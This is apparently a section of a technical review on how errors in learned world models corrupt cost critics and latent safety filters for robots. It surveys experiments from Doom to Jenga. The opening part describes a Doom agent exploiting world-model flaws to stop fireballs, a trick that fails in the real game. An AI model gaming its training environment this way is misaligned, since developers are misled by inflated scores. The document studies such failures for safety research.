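Researchers can directly measure the damage from generated data by training an agent inside a learned world model and then running it in the simulator that the model imitates. Most of these experiments train policies for ordinary tasks, such as surviving, walking or balancing a pole. A cost critic learns from the same kind of rollouts through the same kind of update, so these agents' failures suggest how a safety component could fail.

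### A world model without fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent for a level of the video game Doom entirely inside a learned model of that level. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The level counts as solved when the average score over 100 games is above 750.

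To build the model, Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, which kept a memory of earlier frames, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. The agent had only 1,088 parameters, which an evolutionary algorithm adjusted so that the agent would survive as long as possible in the model.

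In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in some rollouts. It could also move so that a fireball disappeared as it began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent could read the world model's memory as well as the current frame, which made the model's mistakes easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, classes this episode as exploiting a flaw in the environment rather than a badly chosen reward. The reward here (staying alive) was fine, and changing it would not have fixed the problem.

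What helped was randomness. The world model doesn't predict a single next state. It gives a mixture of possible ones with a probability for each, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the next state is drawn from that mixture. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
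|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents got nearly perfect scores in the model but did no better than random play in the real game. A developer who chose the temperature by the score in the model would have picked the agent that did worst of the five in the real game.

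At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so it didn't need a trick. "Fires" and "doesn't fire" are separate parts of the mixture, and at such a low temperature sampling never switched to the part with fireballs. The recorded games were full of fireballs, however. A random player survives for about 210 of a possible 2,100 steps, so nearly all of those games must have ended in death. A hazard can therefore be common in the real data but missing from the generated data because of one sampling setting.

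Raising the temperature made the fireballs reappear. It also made the agent's tricks unreliable, because a movement that made one fireball disappear might not work on the next, so dodging became the better strategy. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game. Fireballs moved more erratically, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason, but it did better in the real game than in the model. At 1.30, the model was so hard that the agent learned less, although its results varied less from game to game.

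Raising the temperature has two limits as a remedy. First, Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature only when they tested the agents in the real game. Second, randomness mostly recombines what the model has already learned. If no recorded game had contained a fireball, a higher temperature would have been very unlikely to produce one.

### Values for places that don't exist

The Doom agent learned directly from how long it survived. Most Dyna agents also train a critic, which gives the world model's errors another way to affect learning. The critic's target for each step includes its own estimate of the next state's value. If the world model generates an impossible next state, the critic still assigns it a value, and no real experience can correct that value.

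In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) call such numbers hallucinated values. They hypothesize that an agent learns worse when it updates its values for real states towards its values for imagined ones.

The experiment used Borderworld, a grid of 42 by 42 cells with a goal in the centre and a border that the agent can never enter. The agent's model was perfect except that it was deliberately made to predict that steps from the edge could lead into the border. Every value estimate started at 1, the reward for reaching the goal. The agent therefore valued the border as highly as the goal and could never go there to correct the estimate.

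The experiment compared several versions of Dyna over 250,000 steps, averaging 30 runs of each. In three versions, the value of a real state could be updated towards the value of an imagined one. These agents improved a little and then stopped, because they kept walking to the edge and trying to enter the border. The two versions that used only real states as targets kept learning. Both use a backward model, which starts from a real state and predicts which states could have led to it. The critic then updates the value of the imagined earlier state towards the value of the real later one. It may still assign an unreasonable value to an impossible cell, but no real cell's value depends on it.

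Aminmansour and colleagues chose both the flaw and the starting values in Borderworld deliberately, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can ruin an agent but not how often it does. To investigate that, they used three standard tasks, with neural world models trained on 100,000 real steps. On Puddleworld (crossing a field with puddles) and Catcher (catching falling objects), the three suspect versions did worse than Q-learning, which uses no world model. They had the same updates from real experience as Q-learning, so the generated data had made them worse. On Cartpole (balancing a pole), two of the three beat Q-learning. Retraining the world model every 32 steps changed some results but not the general pattern.

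These tasks provide less direct evidence than Borderworld. Hallucinated values are hard to measure when the experimenter hasn't planted them. The best version, which runs the model backwards for several steps, also spreads reward information faster, and that may explain part of its lead.

A low starting value is dangerous for a cost critic. Suppose a world model predicts that a skidding robot passes through a wall, and the critic's estimate for the space inside the wall is still 0 because the critic has never trained on states there. Every imagined skid then pulls the critic's estimate for a real collision towards 0. If the estimates started at the highest cost instead, the same error would produce false alarms along every wall, which would be a nuisance but much safer.

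### Help on one benchmark, harm on another

MBPO, a method from Janner and colleagues, adds short imagined rollouts to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns only from real steps. MBPO did well on Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI, and about a thousand papers had cited it by late 2024. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) found only two of those papers that had evaluated it on the DeepMind Control Suite, a similar set of tasks that uses the same physics engine. They ran MBPO on both sets of tasks themselves, with the same settings and six runs per task.

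MBPO with single-step rollouts matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks. On six of the 15 DeepMind Control tasks, MBPO never did better than a random policy, while SAC learned all six. On the other nine, it ranged from learning more slowly than SAC to doing about as well. ALM, another Dyna-style method built on a different base algorithm, also failed on six tasks where a version without imagined rollouts did well.

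Part of the trouble was that the world model was inaccurate. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured its error as the size of the mistake in the predicted observation and reward, divided by the size of the true values, so a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 100%. On the Gym tasks, the error settled well below 25%. On the DeepMind Control tasks where MBPO failed, it settled above 25%, and above 100% on those with Hopper, the one-legged robot. These errors were measured on the model's training data, so it would probably do even worse in unfamiliar states.

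By default, MBPO uses generated data for 95% of each training batch. Lowering that share improved the results on two of the failed tasks. On one of them, in which a humanoid has to stand up, even a small amount of generated data made the results much worse. The critic's estimates were also badly wrong, far too low on most of the failed tasks and too high on the tasks with a four-legged robot.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then tried a series of repairs:

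| Repair | Result on DeepMind Control |
|---|---|
| Larger networks, other learning rates and other retraining schedules for the world model (two tasks) | Smaller prediction errors, but no better policy |
| A perfect model, using the simulator itself to generate the steps (six tasks) | The agent learned where it had failed before, but didn't consistently beat SAC on four of the six |
| Layer normalisation in the critic | Less extreme estimates, but still no consistent gain over SAC |
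| Resetting the world model every 20,000 steps | No visible change |
| Resetting the agent's own networks every 20,000 steps | Large gains on the four-legged tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better on most tasks |

The most surprising result is that the agent often learned no better with generated data than without it, even when a perfect model produced the data and none of the transitions were false. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suspect the training schedule. MBPO makes 20 updates for each real step, while SAC makes one, and networks that train so heavily on a changing stream of data can lose some of their ability to learn. A developer who gets poor results from generated data therefore can't assume that a better generator would fix the problem.

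*Stealing That Free Lunch* overstates the gap between the two benchmarks by calling it fundamental. In October 2025, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* presented two changes to MBPO that let it outperform SAC on every DeepMind Control task tested except the two Hopper tasks. DreamerV3, which also trains its policy on imagined rollouts, already did very well on the suite. So the failure is limited to a particular group of methods and can mostly be repaired. It still went largely unnoticed for about five years in one of the best-known methods in the field, because most researchers tested that method on the benchmark where it worked. Computing time was another obstacle. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimate that one of their comparisons would have taken more than 100 days on a single graphics processor with the original code, and they had to write a faster version to finish it in four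 days.

### Penalties and filters

Most remedies try to identify the bad predictions before they reach the critic. The usual warning sign is ensemble disagreement. MOPO, a method that Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020 for learning from a fixed dataset, turns such a measure of uncertainty into a penalty on every imagined step:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the reward that the model predicts for action a in state s, u is the model's uncertainty about that step, and λ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The agent trains on r̃, so it learns to avoid actions whose results the model can't predict. Lowering λ lets the agent move further from familiar behaviour, which leaves more room for both discovery and exploitation.

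For a cost critic, the penalty should be added instead of subtracted, so that uncertainty makes a step look more harmful. In the example of the false floor over the pit, the model predicts a cost of 0. If λ is 1 and the ensemble's disagreement, u, is 0.5, the critic trains on a cost of 0.5, and a filter with a threshold of 0.2 blocks the step. But if every model in the ensemble predicts floor, u is 0 and there is no penalty.

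*When to Trust Your Data* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a filter that removes a generated step altogether when the state it starts from is too far from every state in the real record. In one version, the filter begins by dropping everything after the first step of each rollout, then relaxes until it accepts all the generated data at the end of training. When the researchers added the filter to MBPO and used longer rollouts than usual, the agent needed fewer real steps to reach the same performance on three Gym tasks. This is thin evidence, because two of the tasks had only one run each. Gym is also the benchmark on which MBPO already works without the filter.

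The filter has a more basic problem as a safety measure. Every rollout starts from a real state, so its first step always passes. The false step into the pit starts from the cell beside the pit, which the robot has visited many times, so the filter would keep it. The filter would also drop imagined steps from unfamiliar positions, such as halfway through a fall, which a cost critic needs to learn about. Losing those examples may slightly reduce a task policy's reward, but it leaves a gap in a cost critic's coverage unless the developer treats everything outside the filter as dangerous.

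Uncertainty measures haven't fixed MBPO's failure on the harder benchmark either. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* tested two methods based on MBPO that use the model's uncertainty to filter, penalise or reject generated data. Both failed in the same way as the original, and the same two changes fixed them.

### Disagreement that fades while the error grows

MBPO's world model predicts positions and speeds. A robot with a camera usually needs a latent world model instead, which compresses each image into a set of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. Developers often add an ensemble to these models too, assuming that its members will disagree more as a rollout goes wrong. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on the model used in Dreamer, the family of agents that includes DreamerV3.

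They trained it on four DeepMind Control tasks, with five runs per task, and added an ensemble of five networks that each predict the next latent state. From each trained model, they picked the ten starting states on which the ensemble agreed most and the ten on which it disagreed most. From each state, they ran the agent inside the model ten times, for 50 steps each time. They then executed the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the true ones.

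When rollouts started from familiar states, the position error grew throughout while the ensemble's disagreement stayed low. When they started from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the same low level, and the error kept growing. In the later steps, the ensemble's disagreement therefore did not show that the imagined robot and the real one were in different places.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to a pull towards familiar states. When they plotted the rollouts in two dimensions, those from unfamiliar states bent back towards the paths that were common in training. Once a rollout is on such a path, the networks in the ensemble agree about the next step because they were trained on many similar steps. Their predictions are probably right for the imagined state, but the robot is no longer in that state. Each network predicts a single step, so the ensemble can't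 detect an error made 30 steps earlier in the rollout. For comparison, they plotted rollouts of an ensemble that predicts positions and speeds directly, on a similar running task. Its rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high.

The drift also caused the model to overestimate reward. Over 5,000 rollouts from random starting states, it consistently predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. When the model received a real observation at every step, its reward predictions were accurate. The overestimates probably arose because a trained agent's familiar states are mostly ones in which it is doing well. If a rollout begins with the robot stumbling but soon drifts back to a normal run, the model predicts the reward for running.

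Berger and colleagues measured the growing error and the inflated reward directly, and both results held for two variants of the model. Their explanation is less certain. It relies on two-dimensional pictures of a much larger space, and they treat the pull as an observation, not a firm finding. They also selected unfamiliar states by how much the ensemble disagreed. This would have excluded any states that were new to the model but on which the ensemble agreed, so the experiment may understate how often the warning fails.

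A penalty like MOPO's would work poorly on such rollouts because it would be large for the first few imagined steps and then shrink when the predictions were least reliable. Berger and colleagues doubt that a better measure of uncertainty alone could fix this and suggest changing how the latent model represents its states.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of detector, a separate network trained only on real transitions to score whether a predicted state could plausibly follow the current one. On two navigation tasks it reached an AUROC of up to 0.80. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad prediction gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The errors were concentrated in small parts of the image. Late in long rollouts, the fifth of the image that looked most suspicious accounted for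 more than 80% of the total error.

This detector doesn't use the action, so it suits predictions that couldn't happen under any action, such as a robot inside a wall. It is less suited to predictions that are possible but don't follow from the chosen action, such as the robot stopping at the edge of the pit when the action would carry it over. Alrasheed and colleagues also tried checking whether the action explained the predicted change, but this added little in their simulators.

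### Errors where data is scarce

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with a much larger model. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, including robot arms, mazes and Atari games, and kept ten more for testing. They define a hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but is wrong. For example, the model might redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data, ignore the action it was given, or show the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

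Three warning scores come from the model itself, and none needs labels or extra training. The first turns the predicted state into an image and back, and measures how much the state changes. The second measures how much the prediction shifts during the last steps of generating it. The third repeats the prediction several times from different random seeds and measures the spread. Each score is divided by the amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise all three.

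On 9,000 unseen sequences of 24 frames, all three scores rose as the predicted video got worse, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Hansen and Wang also tested whether the scores, aggregated by task, could pick out the tasks on which the model failed. One kind of failure was ignoring the action. The other was divergence, which they defined as a rollout no more accurate than repeating the last frame. The table gives the AUROC for each:

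| Warning sign | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Change after converting to an image and back | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability while generating | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Spread across random seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion in the scene | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours in the data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

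The three new scores predicted diverging scenes well, but the amount of motion alone, listed in the lower half of the table, did about as well. The two signs that measure coverage most directly, the distance to the nearest data and the number of frames, were the worst predictors of divergence. This complicates the paper's main claim that hallucination is above all a problem of coverage. However, these two measures are crude, since a task can have many frames that all look alike, and maps of four tasks do show errors clustering in places that rarely appear in the training data.

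Experiments that changed the data support the claim better. When Hansen and Wang continued training with every task sampled equally often, instead of favouring tasks with more frames, rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels on a standard measure of image accuracy. On the ten new tasks, the model at first scored 12.4 decibels lower than a repeated frame. With 50 real episodes per task from a single source, it scored 2.7 to 3.9 decibels higher than a repeated frame, provided that something was acting in those episodes. Human players were the best single source. Episodes in which the agent sought out states with high warning scores gave slightly better results than episodes from an expert policy.

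However, better predictions didn't always lead to better decisions. Hansen and Wang also used the model to plan actions on the new tasks, scoring the results from 0 to 1:

| Extra data from the new tasks | Accuracy compared with a repeated frame | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Seeking high warning scores | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
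| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

Data from random actions made the predictions about 15 decibels more accurate, but planning performance fell slightly, from 0.276 to 0.228. With three test episodes per task, that drop could be chance. Even so, if planning depended on average accuracy, such a large gain should have clearly improved it. Random actions rarely reach the situations that matter for completing a task, and they would also rarely reach those that matter for avoiding an accident.

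### How far the two 2026 results conflict

Berger and colleagues found a warning sign that disappears as the error grows, while Hansen and Wang found three that track the error well. The results differ mostly because the two groups measured different things.

| | Berger and colleagues | Hansen and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Dreamer's recurrent model, trained separately on each of four tasks | One model with 350 million parameters, trained on 200 tasks |
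| Length of test | 50 steps | 24 frames (1.6 seconds of video) |
| Source of the actions | The trained agent, reacting to the imagined states | Recorded sequences |
| Measure of error | Distance between predicted and real body positions | Accuracy of the predicted images |
| Warning sign | Disagreement among five added networks | Three scores from the model's own predictions |
| Comparison | Between earlier and later steps of a rollout | Between different sequences or tasks |

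The last row matters most because a warning score can be good at identifying the tasks on which a model does badly and still fall during each rollout. Suppose the score averages 5 on a hard task and 1 on an easy one, but halves over every rollout. It would separate the two tasks perfectly, but anyone watching it step by step would conclude that the predictions were improving.

The two papers also describe similar failures. In Hansen and Wang's example, the model replaces an unfamiliar maze with a familiar one, and in Berger and colleagues' rollouts, unfamiliar movement turns into familiar movement. Both failures suggest that the models fall back on what their training data covered.

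It is still disputed whether the model's own signals can reveal this kind of substitution. In principle, they could miss it, because a wrong but familiar maze should survive conversion to an image and back with little change, and different random seeds could all produce the same wrong maze. On the ten new tasks, though, the substitution did affect the conversion score, which was about 3.8 before the model had seen any data from them and about 1 after training on all the sources combined. Those tasks were an easy case because they were entirely new. A robot stumbling in a familiar room is a harder case, and closer to what Berger and colleagues tested. Tracking Hansen and Wang's scores at each step of long rollouts in which a trained agent chooses the actions could settle the question.

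### From task policies to safety components

The Doom experiment comes closest to testing a safety component, because its world model predicted the player's death. Rollouts at the lowest temperature contained almost no deaths, so a cost critic trained on them would have learned to rate the room as safe. Hallucinated values and unstable estimates should also occur in cost critics, since the update rule causes them regardless of what quantity the critic estimates.

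The successes carry over less well to safety components. The best Doom agent survived for an average of 1,092 steps over 100 games, well above the 750 needed to solve the level. But with that average, at most 52 games can have lasted the full 2,100 steps, so the agent died in at least 48. A task policy's average reward can be excellent and still give very little information about rare or even fairly common disasters. For the same reason, MBPO's good results on Gym don't show that a cost critic trained on its rollouts would recognise a fall.

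Some remedies also have side effects that matter more for a safety filter than for a policy. At a temperature of 1.15, the Doom agent survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. The policy benefited from training in the harder environment, but a critic trained on the same rollouts would overestimate the danger, and a filter with a fixed threshold would then block some safe actions. The developer would have to recalibrate the filter on real data, including some failures.

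Hansen and Wang's remedy is to collect data where the model does badly. On a physical robot, this carries the same risk as visiting unknown states in Kearns and Singh's method.

The drift that Berger and colleagues observed could be worse for a cost critic than for a policy. The most valuable rollouts for a cost critic begin after something has already gone wrong. If those rollouts drift back to normal walking within a few steps, the critic will learn that a stumbling robot nearly always recovers. Berger and colleagues measured reward, so the drift's effect on predicted harm is an inference.

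## Experiments on safety filters trained inside a learned world model

Several research groups have trained cost critics and safety filters inside learned world models and then counted the accidents, both in simulators and on robot arms. These experiments give more direct evidence about safety components than the behaviour of task policies does. The earlier systems did well on hazards that appeared often in their world models' training data. Later experiments used hazards that were missing from the training data or that the world model predicted wrongly, and some filters failed to stop the robot before it crashed.

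### Cost critics trained on imagined rollouts

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added a cost critic to DreamerV3. Their world model predicts a cost for every imagined state as well as a reward. In one version of the system, each rollout starts from a recorded observation and follows the current policy for 15 imagined steps. The target for the cost critic is

C^λ(s_t) = c(s_t) + γ [(1 − λ) V_c(s_{t+1}) + λ C^λ(s_{t+1})]

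Here c(s_t) is the cost that the world model predicts for the imagined state s_t, V_c is the critic's estimate of later cost, and γ is the discount. λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the target relies on costs further along the rollout rather than on the critic's estimate for the next state. With λ at 0, this is a one-step target, as in the pit example. With λ at 1, the target adds up all the imagined costs and uses the critic only for what follows the last step. For any λ above 0, an imagined collision at step 10 raises the targets for all nine states before it, so if the world model fails to predict that collision, all nine targets are too low.

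The policy then learns to maximize reward minus a penalty for predicted cost, and the penalty's weight rises while predicted cost is above a set limit. A second version instead plans at every step, simulating many action sequences and choosing among those with acceptable predicted cost. It estimates that cost by scaling the average simulated cost per step to the length of a whole episode. Huang and colleagues chose this cruder estimate to avoid the cost critic's errors.

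Huang and colleagues tested both versions on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal without touching obstacles. On five tasks with camera images as input, the version with 15-step rollouts earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent with a world model, and cut the safety cost by 94.3%, to close to zero. Changing the size of the world model's latent state, or the part of its training that reconstructs images, greatly affected the cost. They concluded that the safety gains depend on how accurately the model predicts the states that matter for safety.

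SafeDreamer could easily collect many examples of the hazard. During training, its agent took two million steps in the real simulator, where hitting an obstacle does no damage, and recorded every collision. SafeDreamer therefore shows that a cost critic can learn from imagined rollouts when the world model has seen the hazard often. This result does not cover a delivery robot that has never entered a pit.

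*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) came closer to that position by starting from a fixed record. Its method, which builds on SafeDreamer, trains first on 600 recorded episodes, a third of them from an unsafe policy, and then for 500,000 steps in the simulator. After the first phase, the average cost per episode over five tasks was about 7.6 for FOSP and 7.8 for SafeDreamer trained on the same record. After the second phase, it was about 0.5 and 1.0. Real experience in the simulator thus removed roughly nine tenths of the cost remaining after training on the record and on rollouts from it.

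When safe episodes dominated the record, the policy earned high rewards but often broke the safety constraints, and when unsafe episodes dominated, it became too cautious to explore. Cao, Xin and their co-authors attribute both results to the world model, which predicts costs badly when its data is unbalanced and so introduces errors into the critic.

The method was also used on a Franka robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. In three tasks with obstacles or targets missing from the recorded data, the arm broke the constraints in 50–60% of tests at first, and still did so in 20–30% after a short period of practice on the real robot. These rates are rough because each task had only 20 tests, but they fell in all three tasks. The practice required the arm to make real attempts at the dangerous task.

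### How a latent safety filter works

A cost critic like SafeDreamer's shapes one policy during training. A safety filter has to check actions from any policy, including a human operator, while the robot is running. The kind that robotics researchers now train inside world models is called a latent safety filter, because it works on the compressed latent state z instead of on camera images. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe its four parts:

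1. A failure classifier, l(z), learns from recorded observations with the labels "safe" and "failed". A score below 0 means that the failure is already happening.
2. A safety value, V(z), rates the future. If it is below 0, the robot will fail whatever it does. If it is above 0, at least one way of staying safe remains.
3. A fallback policy chooses the action that leads to the highest safety value.
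4. A threshold, δ, is a small number at or above 0. Before each action, the world model predicts the next state, and the fallback policy takes over if the value of that state is not above δ.

Only the failure classifier learns directly from real failures. The safety value and the fallback policy learn from imagined rollouts that start from recorded states. They do so by solving an equation from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a failure is unavoidable:

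V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

The equation takes a maximum because the robot can choose its best action. The minimum preserves the worst moment on the path, so later safe steps can't make up for a collision. Unlike a cost critic, which adds up harm, this equation measures only how close the robot comes to failing. Higher values are better, the opposite of a cost critic's scale.

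Suppose a robot arm has tipped a vase so far that it will fall whatever the arm does next. The vase hasn't fallen yet, so the classifier gives the present state a score of 0.5, but every next state has a true value of −1. The correct value of the present state is therefore min{0.5, −1} = −1, and the filter should have intervened earlier. Now suppose the world model is right about every action except a quick pull to the left, which it wrongly predicts will lead to a safe state with a value of +1. The maximum over actions is then +1, so the value of the present state becomes min{0.5, 1} = 0.5, and a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would not intervene.

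The error also spreads backwards. If the state one step earlier has a score of 0.8 and every action from it leads to the tipped vase, its value should also be −1, but the filter computes min{0.8, 0.5}, which is 0.5. The equation doesn't reduce the error with distance, so every state from which the arm can reach the imaginary escape may look safe. By contrast, a safe state with a correct score looks unsafe only if the model is wrong about every action that would really keep the robot safe. The equation therefore tends to overestimate safety, because taking the maximum over actions favours overrated ones.

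In practice, developers train with a discounted version of the equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

They need the discount because the original equation can have many solutions. If a robot stands still in a state with a score of 0.5, the original equation becomes V = min{0.5, V}, and every number up to 0.5 satisfies it. The discounted equation has only one solution, 0.5. But the discount does little to correct the false escape. With γ at 0.99, the correct value of the state with the tipped vase is −0.985, and the false value is still 0.5.

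The fallback policy has the same fault. It would respond to the tipped vase by pulling left, because that action has the highest predicted value, so a filter can make things worse even when it intervenes.

In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) also point out that a value trained only on the fallback policy's behaviour is inaccurate for the actions that the task policy proposes. This is a particular problem for filters that adjust an action slightly instead of replacing it, because they need accurate values for those actions.

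### The car that jumped out of danger

Seo and colleagues give an example of an imaginary escape. Their simulated car drives at constant speed, can only steer, and has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The training data contained no drives into the rectangle. When the world model predicted such a drive, the car entered the rectangle and then jumped to a safe spot outside it. A safety value trained on such rollouts will rate the route into the rectangle as safe.

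Their remedy, called UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It adds an ensemble of five or ten small networks, which learn from the recorded data to predict the next latent state. Each network predicts an average and a spread, and the measure of disagreement discounts randomness that all the networks expect. What remains should reflect a lack of knowledge. The filter then replaces the classifier's score with

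min{ l(z), κ (ε − u) }

where u is the disagreement about the step that led to z, ε is the highest disagreement allowed, and κ is a positive constant. Suppose the networks disagree about the quick pull to the left, so that the second term is −0.3. The imaginary escape is then worth at most −0.3 instead of +1, the value of the tipped state is negative, and the filter steps in.

The detector needs the action as input as well as the predicted state, because a car that has jumped to a safe spot looks normal there. In one test on the car, Seo and colleagues compared the final safety values with the correct ones, which they could compute because the car's motion is simple. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states, so guessing scores 50%. A filter whose detector received only the predicted state reached 77%, compared with 92% for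 one whose detector received the preceding state and the action, and 94% for the ensemble.

Another experiment varied the coverage of the data directly. The car had to avoid a single round obstacle. The record contained 1,000 expert drives that never entered the region from which a crash is unavoidable, plus a changing number of random drives, some of which did. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the two safety values:

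| Random drives in the record | Plain filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 97% |

When the recorded data contained no dangerous drives, the plain filter did no better than guessing. With 500 random drives, it performed as well as UNISafe. Disagreement among networks is therefore useful as a substitute only while such data is missing. Collecting the 500 random drives on a real robot would involve dozens of crashes.

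In the same experiment, averaging over all the starts hid the difference between the two filters. With 50 random drives in the record, Seo and colleagues started the car from about 10,000 positions from which it could still stay safe. The plain filter's fallback policy kept it safe from 98% of them, and UNISafe's from 97%. Among 181 difficult starts in which the car was facing the obstacle, the plain fallback kept it safe in 63% and UNISafe's in 82%.

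### Blocks and a wooden tower

A harder task used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 episodes by a Dreamer policy, some of which ended in failure. Seo and colleagues then ran 1,000 test episodes. They repeated the test with a second policy, a diffusion policy that had learned the task by imitating 200 safe episodes:

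| Task policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Dreamer | Plain | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Dreamer | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Diffusion | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Diffusion | Plain | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Diffusion | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

With the Dreamer policy, the plain filter prevented about a quarter of the failures and UNISafe prevented about half. UNISafe overrode the policy on 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the plain filter, and more episodes ran out of time with UNISafe.

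The diffusion policy failed more often with the plain filter than without it, probably because the filter's data came from the Dreamer policy and the diffusion policy led the arm into states that the world model had learned less well. In a harder version of the task, with blocks of different sizes, weights and friction, the diffusion policy again did slightly worse with the plain filter, failing in 62% of episodes against 58% without it. Seo and colleagues report that the filter detected the danger too late and then made an abrupt, unsafe movement. An unreliable fallback policy would produce this result, which shows that adding a safety filter can make a robot less safe.

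The hardware test used Jenga, in which the arm has to slide a block out of a wooden tower without knocking the tower over. The recorded data contained 720 episodes, 90 of which ended in a collapse. The researchers replayed the actions from 50 of these collapses and let each filter try to intervene. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe. The plain filter did worse despite having a stricter threshold, which it had because its values were consistently too high.

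This is a large difference, but it was measured on replays of recorded actions, which don't respond to the filter the way a policy or a human operator would. All 50 recordings also ended in failure, so they can't show how often the filter would interrupt a good move. The tower had nearly the same arrangement every time, and the filter couldn't handle other arrangements.

### A slippery road

UNISafe depends on the networks disagreeing when the world model is wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tests a case where the networks agree even though the world model is wrong. The car has the same simple steering, but it goes 1.5 times as fast on one slippery part of the road. The world model learned from 1,500 drives on a road without the slippery part, so it underestimates how far the car moves per step there.

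The car crashed into an obstacle under both the plain filter and UNISafe. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed when the car sped up, and it was still below the alarm threshold when the car crashed. On a map of the whole road, the disagreement looked the same on the slippery part as elsewhere. All the networks had learned from the same drives at normal speed, so they made the same wrong predictions. Berger and colleagues had already found that disagreement could stay low as errors grew, but in their case this happened because a rollout drifted towards familiar states.

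A third filter, ACoFi, also failed. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) had proposed it in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* to detect when the critic is too optimistic. Before each action, ACoFi records the critic's estimate, Q. After the action, it computes a new estimate for the same step, R, from the failure score and the critic's value for the state the robot has reached. If R is lower than Q, the critic was too optimistic, and the filter becomes stricter. Otherwise, ACoFi's measure of over-optimism is zero and the filter stays the same. On the slippery road, this measure stayed at zero for several steps after the car had entered the slippery part.

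For example, suppose the car is already going too fast to avoid the obstacle, so the true value is −1. The critic learned from rollouts with a slower car, which could still turn away, so its estimate Q is 0.5. One step later, the camera correctly shows that the car is closer to the obstacle than the world model predicted. But the critic's value for the new position is still based on a slower car, so it is 0.5 again. If the failure score is also 0.5, R is 0.5, and the difference between Q and R is zero. Q and R differ only once the car is so close that even a slow car would be in danger, and by then it may be too late to turn.

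Training adjusts a critic until the two sides of the value equation match inside the world model. A perfectly trained critic will therefore pass a check that they match in any world model, even one where cars can drive through walls. Agreement between the critic and its own later estimate shows that training has succeeded, but not that the world model is right. ACoFi uses real observations, so it is better than a check made entirely inside the world model, but it evaluates them only with the critic whose errors it is supposed to find.

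The same circularity affects Huriot and colleagues' tests of their method, ACoFi. In one experiment, a simulated car had to reach goals among obstacles for 1,000 steps. A filter with a fixed threshold allowed an average of 140 unsafe steps, while ACoFi allowed between 20 and 54, depending on its setting. The experiment counted a step as unsafe when the learned critic rated the state as unsafe, and it didn't count collisions. It therefore shows that ACoFi kept the car in states that the critic rated highly, which is what ACoFi was designed to do. The critic did have one advantage over most latent filters, because its failure score in training came from true distances to the obstacles.

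### Correcting the filter from observed errors

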